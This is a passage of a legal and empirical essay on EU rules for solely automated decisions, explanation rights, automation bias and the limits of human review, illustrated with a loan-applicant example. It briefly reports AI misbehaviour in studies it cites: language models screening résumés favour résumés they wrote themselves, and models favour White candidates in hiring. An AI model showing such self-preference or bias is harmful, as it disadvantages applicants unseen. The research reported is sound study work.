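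The article doesn't specify who must consider the person's views. If it has to be a human with influence over the result, the decision is arguably no longer solely automated, and the convention is close to the GDPR. If software may do it, the convention permits the machine hearing described above. The participation argument is compatible with either reading. The convention also has an exception for decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's interests, so a state can limit the right.

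### Knowing what to contest

A hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know what she has to answer. If the lender tells the applicant only that her score was too low, she can say that she is reliable, but she can't point out that the score counted a stranger's debt against her. The directive partly met this need by giving people the right to know the logic of automated processing.

Bygrave concluded that this right required controllers to understand and document the logic of their systems, including at least the categories of data used and the role each category played. Machine learning made this harder. Bygrave later doubted that the GDPR's drafters had fully appreciated the difficulty facing a controller that must explain a system it struggles to understand.

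The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and scholars disagreed about whether this entitled people to an explanation of the decision made about them or only to a general description of the system. The CJEU settled much of the dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated insufficient creditworthiness. The customer asked the agency how it had reached that result.

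The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision can't effectively express their point of view or challenge it.

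It also suggested that a controller could explain a decision by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the lender tells the loan applicant that without a certain debt her score would have been 615, which is above the cut-off of 600. She then knows which entry to check, and finds that the debt belongs to someone else. If the lender instead tells her that her house moves took 70 points off her score, she knows which criterion to dispute.

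This kind of explanation is most useful for correcting factual errors. The applicant can learn from it that moving house lowers the score, but not whether people who move often repay less reliably, or why the lender set the cut-off at 600. She would need that information to argue that the criterion is unfair to everyone, as the averaging was in Australia. The ruling also gives her no power over the outcome, since a lender can explain its decision perfectly and refuse her again.

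Companies often answer such requests by claiming that their methods are trade secrets. The court ruled that a controller making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

Djeffal gives a stronger example of justified secrecy. Tax authorities use automated systems to pick out returns that may be fraudulent, and people who knew how the systems worked could evade them. German tax law therefore keeps the details secret. Djeffal suggests that independent oversight may sometimes protect people's rights better than transparency. Oversight may well catch more errors, but an inspector who checks the system on a taxpayer's behalf does not give her a part in the decision.

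### Understanding as an interest of its own

The CJEU valued explanations largely because they help people contest decisions. Bygrave argues that people also have an interest in understanding how others judge them, whether or not they intend to contest a decision. He treats this interest as part of a broader one he calls "cognitive sovereignty", which is people's ability and entitlement to understand their surroundings and their place in them with reasonable accuracy, especially where this affects their choices.

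Bygrave takes the term from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in the 1980s that people were losing the ability to judge for themselves what endangered them and coming to depend on outside experts. He sets a lower standard than Beck seems to have. Nobody can understand everything unaided, so he asks only that a person be able to get reliable knowledge from others and use it. The loan applicant needn't be able to read the lender's code if a debt adviser can explain to her what it does.

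Bygrave gives two reasons for the entitlement. He connects the interest with dignity, because people learn who they are partly by understanding the world and their relation to others. People also need to understand their surroundings to avoid dangers. Groups can share the interest, as when residents of a neighbourhood want to know why lenders keep refusing them. He concedes that the idea is not new, since Norwegian scholars argued in the early 1970s that people had an interest in knowing who processed data about them and why. He chose the grand name partly for its rhetorical weight against organisations that want to keep their systems secret.

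Understanding a decision is different from taking part in it, and a person may want or get only one of them. A pension claimant whose income is far above the limit may have nothing to contest, yet still want to know why the office refused her. A loan applicant might change the lender's decision by writing a letter, yet never learn which part of the letter mattered.

Bygrave regards this interest as only implicit in the reasons behind Article 22, and as more visible in the GDPR's duties to provide information. That seems right, because the interest gives no special reason to object to machines. A loan applicant refused on an officer's hunch knows as little about why as one refused by an inscrutable model. She may learn more from software that follows a simple decision tree, which Bygrave notes is easier to explain than a neural network. Convention 108+ reflects this better than a rule limited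 to solely automated decisions, because its Article 9(1)(c) entitles people to learn the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, even if a human made the final decision.

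## The machine's appearance of objectivity and people's deference to it

In 1992 the European Commission justified the rewritten rule by warning of a danger it had not mentioned in 1990. It said that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give the result too much weight and abandon his own responsibilities. The Commission expected this danger to grow as software became more sophisticated, and it singled out expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

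The warning makes three claims: results look objective, they are less objective than they look, and people defer to them because of how they look. The Commission argued for none of these, and only the word "apparently" implies the second. Some of the claims could also be true without the others. If a credit score were as objective as it looked, a loan officer would not be mistaken to rely on it. And an officer who knew how rough the score was might still follow it, because checking takes an hour and nobody will blame her for accepting the computer's result.

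### Why results look objective

Suppose a loan officer at the lender sees the applicant's score of 540 before she decides. The number is exact, every other officer would get the same one, and the software has no grudge against the applicant. If a colleague had written that the applicant "seems unreliable", the officer would probably ask why. She is less likely to ask what the 540 is based on, although the evidence for it may be no better.

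Some experiments suggest that people expect more of machines than of people from the start. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human assistant.

In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people played a trust game. Each player saw a stranger's earlier choices, judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

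So the label alone can give advice more weight. But the players may have assumed that the AI had information they didn't, rather than that it was objective.

Language models can look credible for other reasons. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their advice, unlike older automated advice, comes with fluent explanations and has the same voice on every subject, including those on which the user cannot check it. Three confident paragraphs about an applicant's finances might be harder to doubt than a number. This is still partly a guess. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors defer more, but found no studies that had tested this directly.

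### Where choices enter a score

The second claim doesn't depend on psychology. To produce the 540, people at the lender had to decide what to predict, which data to use and how much risk to accept.

The lender wants to know whether the applicant will be a bad borrower, and somebody has to define "bad". It could mean paying thirty days late, paying ninety days late or never repaying. A woman who moved house, missed a letter and paid six weeks late is a bad borrower only under the first definition. The lender could also choose to predict profit. A reliable customer who repays early might then score poorly, because she pays little interest.

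The training data also reflect people's choices. A model that learns from the lender's past borrowers learns only about people who received loans, since nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. If loan officers used to turn away most applicants with irregular incomes, the model has few such borrowers to learn from, and its prediction for a new one is little better than a guess, even though it is still given as a three-digit number. Somebody also decided that the model should consider house moves, which counted against the trainee doctor.

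The cut-off involves a value judgement even if every prediction is correct. Suppose that applicants who score 600 have a 10% chance of defaulting and those who score 540 have a 15% chance. The lender earns €300 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses €2,700 on each default. If *p* is the chance of default, its expected profit on a loan is

300(1 − *p*) − 2,700*p* = 300 − 3,000*p*.

This reaches zero when *p* is 10%, so the lender sets its cut-off at 600 and refuses our applicant. If a default cost only €1,200, the expected profit would be 300 − 1,500*p*, the lender would break even at 20%, and the applicant would get the loan with the same score.

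The calculation also counts only the lender's money. Out of 100 applicants who score 540, 85 would have repaid, but the lender refuses all 100. A public lender that cared about the harm to those 85 people might accept a lower score. More data could improve the estimate that 15% would default, but couldn't settle how much the interests of people wrongly refused should count.

None of this makes the score inaccurate, and it is objective in one respect, because two applicants with identical data get identical scores. Loan officers are less consistent. They too have to decide which borrowers count as bad and how much risk is too much, but an applicant can at least see that a person has made a judgement.

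Software can also favour some people for reasons that nobody chose. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models screening résumés preferred those they had written themselves, even when the content was of equal quality. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written résumés. An employer who saw only the shortlist would have no reason to suspect this bias.

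### Two kinds of error

The third claim, that people defer, has received the most study. Researchers call this tendency automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant because of a debt, although a letter in the file proves that the debt is someone else's. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the software raises no alarm about a forged payslip, the officer may never look at the payslip.

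This research began in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. The wrong engine was shut down by 75% of the pilots who had the automated checklist, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. For half of them, a computerised monitor announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always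 right.

The monitor gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed 2.44 of the six on average, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the monitor made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the monitor did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The monitor prevented more errors than it caused, so it would be worth keeping if only the total mattered.

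The students' opinions of the monitor fit the Commission's explanation poorly. They estimated that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they followed it without thinking it was incontrovertible. Students who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors, which is closer to what the Commission said about abandoning responsibility and to Thyraud's earlier worry about officials.

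In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did a prompt to verify each recommendation. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed wrong recommendations less often, on average 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

### Whether experts defer too

The students using a joystick were in a very different position from a loan officer reviewing a single file, because their attention was divided and nothing important depended on the outcome. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in tasks people do one at a time, such as reading scans for cancer.

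*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, which makes it hard to argue that expertise prevents deference. The researchers had made up the product and made it wrong unusually often, so these figures don't measure how many mistakes radiologists make in practice.

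These radiologists might not have looked closely enough, or they might have formed a correct view and then given it up. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They think weak bias is a kind of negligence, whereas strong bias means treating the machine as a higher authority than one's own judgement.

Strong bias, where people abandon a better judgement of their own for a worse one from a machine, seems to be less common. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates.

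Jovchevski and colleagues argue that being unsure of your own judgment doesn't excuse deferring to a machine when you have a specific reason to distrust it in the case at hand. This answers someone who might object that an unsure pathologist is right to trust a good system, even if it sometimes misleads her. Their example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an unusual income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. He knows that the scoring system was trained on too few people who live on short-term work, yet when it labels the applicant a high risk, he defers to it because it has usually been right before. Their argument seems right, but it also means that deference is a mistake only when the person has, or could easily get, evidence against the machine.

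### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in decisions of the kind public officials make and did not find it. In their first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands received a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

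A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Again, it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction, but participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

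The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

If selective adherence is the real problem, the Commission misidentified the cause. A prejudiced official would accept a prejudiced prediction from a colleague as readily as from a machine. The machine's apparent objectivity might still matter afterwards, because the official could use a neutral-looking score to defend the decision.

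In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, across 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, participants read five résumés and picked three people to interview. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time, whether the bias matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them.

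The moderately biased recommendations copied the bias of real language models, which had favoured White candidates over Black ones about 83% of the time. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor could still be swayed by them in some circumstances, much as Skitka's students followed a monitor they underrated.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. The prediction about the teacher contradicted other evidence, so people had a reason to reject it and perhaps needed a prejudice to accept it. Wilson and colleagues made their candidates equally qualified, so a recommendation could decide between them without contradicting the résumés. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition, this isn't automation bias, because the participants ignored no contrary evidence. It would still be serious for candidates, because many real applicants are about equally qualified and a biased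 tie-breaker applied thousands of times would exclude a lot of people. But the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people followed the advice *because* it came from a machine.

### Advice from language models that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to stop following bad advice. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, GPT-4.5, which argued for the answers the researchers had assigned it. Its answers to the first four questions were all right for some students and all wrong for others. The researchers measured how often students adopted the model's answer to the fifth.

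In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those with the reliable model adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose model had been wrong every time. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without learning the correct answers, and 90% of those with the reliable model adopted its answer, compared with 89% of those with the unreliable one.

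These rates are very high partly because the fifth question was one on which the student had little confidence. A third experiment, with 420 students, used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had been getting feedback, 67% gave up the right answer when the model had a good record, and 21% did when it had a bad one. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

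Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer the AI assistant considered correct, which is much more like a credit score. Averaged over all conditions, 17% of these students changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The bare result was much less persuasive here than an argument, although the Commission had worried about the authority of bare results. However, the students were about 95% sure of their answers beforehand, and few loan officers can be that sure about an applicant, so the finding may not apply to lending.

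It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the adviser being a machine. In the first experiment, the instructions mentioned only "an advisor" and warned that it might be wrong. In a fourth experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The models may have seemed more authoritative, or they may have argued better.

Feedback made the most difference in these experiments, but lenders get it only on the loans they approve. A loan officer who follows a high score eventually finds out if the borrower defaults, but if she follows a low score and refuses somebody who would have repaid, she never finds out. A system that is too harsh on people with irregular incomes could therefore keep its good reputation for years.

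### When people trust machines too little

People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, write that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may avoid or override it, even when it clearly outperforms human judgement.

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement. Less often they ignored it, and they rarely deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence of how often officials defer, because officials may not notice that they are deferring and have reason not to admit it. Still, the officials were describing their actual jobs, which most of the experiments did not involve.

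Some medical trials also found little deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who had none, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 did well by itself but access to it did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, so the doctors apparently made little use of the good advice available to them.

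*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by working quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. The studies that did find bias in such settings found much weaker effects, though the radiologists do not fit this pattern.

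People seem most likely to defer to a machine when its output is hard to check and they have little knowledge to check it against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, time pressure moved participants' final estimates closer to the AI's. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but this may also have led them to neglect good advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often.

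Distrust is more likely when people have just seen the machine fail, or when they know the subject well and already have a firm view. A sense of personal responsibility also seems to help prevent errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly.

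A loan officer with forty files to finish by the evening and no specialist knowledge of irregular incomes is more likely to defer to the system. An experienced officer who remembers its last embarrassing mistake may be inclined to distrust it. The Commission wrote only that a decision-maker "may" attach too much weight to a result, and the evidence supports that claim but not the broader one that people generally do.

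People sometimes defer to a machine for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the professional risk of their decisions. If a released prisoner commits another crime, a judge who followed the tool is easier to defend than one who overruled it. The tool's appearance of objectivity did not deceive these judges, though they may have been counting on it to persuade other people.

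### A rule for decisions that no human makes

The Commission wrote that a human decision-maker may trust a machine's result too much and that "therefore" nobody should have to accept an adverse decision based solely on an automated personality profile. This inference is strange, because if software refuses a loan and nobody at the lender looks at the application, there is no decision-maker to trust the score too much.

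The memorandum resolves part of the puzzle. It explains the word "solely" by saying that the law prohibits the "strict application by the user" of the system's results. The Commission was evidently imagining a person who receives a result and carries it out. Bygrave's reading of "solely" covers this person too. Both the warning and the rule therefore apply to the loan officer if she refuses everyone below 600 without opening a file.

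For a lender with no loan officers, the deference has to come earlier, from the managers. They may have been so impressed by the scores that they stopped employing people to check them, and so gave too much weight to thousands of future results at once. But they may instead have tested the system carefully and found that it made fewer mistakes than their staff. Another worry is that without officers, nobody could notice the stranger's debt, which even an officer with the file in front of her may overlook. This is reasonable, but it concerns uncorrected errors rather than deference, and it assumes that officers correct more mistakes than they add.

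The rule also does not cover some of the cases that worried the Commission. Suppose the loan officer spends ten minutes on the file, concludes that the applicant would probably repay, and then refuses the loan because the score is only 540. The officer has given the machine too much weight, as the pathologists did when they abandoned their better estimates. But she has also assessed the case, so the decision is not solely automated and the applicant cannot use the rule to challenge it.

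The Commission accepted that software could aid decisions, provided that human judgement had its place. Under the 1992 draft, human judgement had to be in proportion to the danger that a fully computerised decision would pose to the person, so the law would have relied most on a human to assess the machine's result when the danger was greatest. In its commentary on the article, the Commission doesn't explain why this human would be any less likely to defer to the machine than the one it warned about.

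## Whether a human decision-maker in the process answers the concern

A restriction on decisions made "solely" by machines is easy to avoid if any human involvement exempts a decision. A lender could pay someone to press "confirm" on every refusal, and loan applicants would lose the rule's protection without getting anyone's judgement in return. So the rule can only work if the human has to do more than be present.

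### What "solely" has to mean

At a minimum, the human must meet both parts of Bygrave's test by actively assessing the case and having real influence over the outcome. A loan officer who studies the file and concludes that the applicant would repay still fails the test if the software accepts only the answer it recommended. An officer who reverses one refusal in ten on a whim also fails, because she changes outcomes without assessing anything.

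In 1992 the European Commission proposed a proportionality rule for the "share" of human judgement in a decision. A lender, for example, would have had to take more care over a mortgage than over a small overdraft. The rule covered how much human judgement was needed, but the Commission left open what the human must be able to do. The directive of 1995 dropped the requirement.

In their joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities asked more specifically for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French institution that protects users of public services, explains that authority means the organisation recognises the reviewer's power to act, and competence means she has the intellectual and practical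 means to carry out the review. For example, a trainee lacks the authority if he needs a manager's signature to lend to anyone with a score below 600, and even an experienced officer lacks the means if she sees only the score of 540.

The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, whom the Defender of Rights cites, adds that the reviewer must know how the algorithm works and where it fails, and must consider whether the case is unusual. An officer with full authority and a complete file could still refuse the trainee doctor's application if he didn't know that the model counts house moves, or never asked whether she moved because of a hospital's training programme.

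### When the score is already the decision

These tests all concern a reviewer inside the organisation that decides, but in the SCHUFA case the score came from outside. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be the decision.

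The court took the conditions of Article 22 in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, because the article covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as those with legal effects, and under a recital a decision "may include a measure". The court dealt with "solely" in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the scoring as automated in its question. On the effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. It concluded that producing the score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in granting credit.

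The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask only the lender for the logic behind it, and lenders generally don't have that information. The agency has it but wouldn't have to give it to her, because it wouldn't have made the decision. The court also held that Article 22 contains a prohibition in principle, which a controller can infringe even if the person never objects. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute on scoring provided one, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

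The court applied "solely" in an odd way, asking whether a machine had produced the score but not whether anyone at the bank had assessed the application. The bank's employees mattered only at the next step, when the court considered how strongly the bank relied on the score. This makes rubber-stamping, where a person approves a machine's output without really assessing it, much less useful as a way around the rule. If loan officers always follow the score, they strengthen the case that the agency made the decision.

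However, a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about what banks do. A bank that lent to a third of the people with insufficient scores might not be drawing "strongly" on the scores, and the court gave no threshold. The same uncertainty about how much a score determines a decision can arise inside one organisation. French family allowance funds give recipients risk scores that affect whom they check for error and fraud, and the Defender of Rights asks what should happen when one fully automated stage plays a decisive role in a longer procedure.

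### Later rulings and fines

German courts have struggled with the question of reliance. In the title of *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) accuses them of following a "principle of ineffectiveness". Janal identifies three central rulings from 2023 and 2025 in which the CJEU limited credit agencies' processing and strengthened people's rights to information.

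On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the cases of four people who wanted the credit agency SCHUFA to explain their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with a person, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse just by calling its method a business secret.

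SCHUFA still won its appeals, because the lower court in Dresden has to examine each score individually. The federal court criticised six regional courts for asking too much of consumers, who can rarely see how a bank uses a score. It also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. No bank receives the base score, so that doubt makes sense if the right depends on a decision.

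Regulators have found it easier to act where no human took part. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give people meaningful information about automated rejections of their credit card applications, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. The fine was for poor explanations, so it doesn't show that the rejections were unlawful.

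The Dutch data protection authority objected to the decisions themselves when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, says that Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

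The case is harder when a company has an employee click the "deactivate" button. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027. They will probably have to judge recruiters who can reject a candidate with one click and seldom have a reason to disagree with the software.

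### Reviewers in name only

French public services show that a human reviewer can be formally part of a decision and still do very little. University applicants apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and admissions boards rank them, often with the help of an algorithm. The Constitutional Council accepted this on the understanding that the board, and then the head of department, would assess the merits of each application, so that no decision would rest solely on an algorithm.

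The Defender of Rights doubts that boards can do this. In 2018 the law degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne attracted 14,777 applications, and boards have about a month. Ten people working on nothing else for eight hours a day over twenty days would have had six and a half minutes for each application. A senator said that another Paris university's algorithm screened out a significant proportion of applicants in the first ranking, with no human involved in those cases.

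The institution found firmer evidence when it investigated Affelnet, the system that allocates places at upper secondary schools. In 2021 a girl with good grades was rejected by every school she had chosen. Her parents asked for the data and found that her record showed 0.000 for school assessments. The education authority said such a figure could mean a pupil was exempt or absent, but nobody had checked. A committee was supposed to assist the regional director with these decisions, but the authority could provide no information about its involvement or opinions. The Defender of Rights concluded that the decision had been entirely automated, and that many others probably were too.

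This was one complaint, and the estimate of how many other pupils were affected is a guess. But the small number of complaints is poor evidence that the problem is rare, because people seldom see how an authority reached a decision. The girl's parents found the error only because the result was so implausible. A pupil whose assessments had been recorded slightly too low might have accepted the rejection.

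Authorities also have an incentive to call a decision partly automated. French law bars them from basing fully automated decisions on sensitive data, such as health data. A disability office that needs health data therefore has a strong reason to say that an official decides, whatever the official does in practice.

The legal scholar Liane Huttner has proposed testing whether the software's output is "directly applicable", meaning clear, precise and complete enough to supply the substance of the decision without interpretation. An instruction to refuse a loan is directly applicable, and the Defender of Rights suggests applying the rules on full automation whenever an authority uses such an output. This test avoids judging the official's effort, and inspectors could check it more easily than they could check what an official was thinking. But an organisation could have its software print "elevated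 concern" instead of "refuse" and then train its staff to refuse everyone with that label.

### When a real review makes things worse

A reviewer who does assess each case can still lower the number of correct decisions. Let *a* be the share of yes-or-no cases in which the machine is right. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors, but also overturns a share *f* of its right answers. The correct decisions are then the right answers she leaves alone plus the errors she corrects, so joint accuracy is

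*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

Suppose the lender's software is right 90% of the time, and the loan officer corrects 30% of its errors and overturns 5% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 applications, the software gets 900 right, and she wrongly overturns 45 of those. It gets 100 wrong, and she corrects 30. That leaves 885 correct decisions, a joint accuracy of 88.5%, which is lower than the software's accuracy alone. She lowers accuracy even though she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, because the software gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

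Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, which is the same as

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When the software is right 90% of the time, the officer improves accuracy only if *d*, the share of its errors she corrects, is more than nine times *f*, the share of its correct decisions she wrongly overturns. If the software were right only 70% of the time, the same officer would raise accuracy to 75.5%. She is more useful with a poor system than with a good one if she is equally good at spotting errors in both.

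Deference lowers both *d* and *f*. For an officer who confirms every decision, both are zero, so accuracy stays at 90% and she adds only delay and a salary. The least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right in about 20% of the cases where the AI was wrong. A loan officer with that rate of correction would improve accuracy only if she overturned fewer than about 2.2% of the right answers.

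The formula treats all errors alike, which is a serious simplification. If the officer reads only the refusals, as the Commission implies by suggesting a "flesh-and-blood" study, she can overturn a refusal but not an approval. No applicant loses a loan because of her, but the lender may make more mistakes, and some applicants may receive loans they can't repay.

The formula also shows why an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of review. The Conseil d'État regards a high rate as one of the main signs of automation bias, though the Defender of Rights warns that statistics alone aren't conclusive. The officer in the example approves 92.5% of results, and even a perfect reviewer would approve 90%. A colleague who overturned 7.5% of results at random would have the same approval rate as the officer, but joint accuracy would fall to 84%.

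### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm beyond the individual case. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for it in some form. He objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems.

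The second objection builds on the first. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that makes many mistakes. Legislators hesitate, but agree after the agency promises that an official will review every result. If officials can't catch the mistakes, the agency is now using a faulty system that it might never have been allowed to use without the promise, and people worry less about it because they are told a human is in charge.

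Parcoursup closely resembles this. The Constitutional Council's approval depended on boards assessing each application, but with so many applications, it is doubtful that they do. The case doesn't prove Green's causal claim, because France might have adopted a similar system anyway, with different safeguards. It is generally hard to know which systems legislators would have rejected without the promise of a human reviewer.

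Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision before adopting one, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the justification. Agencies could keep their human reviewers, but Green argues that having them shouldn't count in a system's favour until someone has shown that they help.

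The Defender of Rights gives an example that supports his emphasis on the system as a whole. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective university, wrote its own algorithm for ranking applicants, which compares students' grades with their class average and favours grant holders. In 2023, 19% of the applicants it found eligible came from a scheme that widens access to higher education. With the ministry's standard tool, the figure would have been only 3%. The people who chose the criteria affected the outcome for these students far more than a board member with a few minutes per file could have.

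### Who takes the blame

Thyraud feared in 1977 that officials would hide behind the computer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that the organisation and the makers of the technology will hide behind a human. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

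One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the panel's designers had made those mistakes much more likely.

A loan officer could end up in a similar position. Suppose she has forty files to finish by evening and approves the software's refusal of an applicant, which is based on the stranger's debt. When the applicant complains, the lender replies that a trained employee reviewed the case and overlooked the error. This is true, but the lender set the number of files and bought the software. The officer may also tell the applicant that the computer decided, so both she and the lender can shift the blame.

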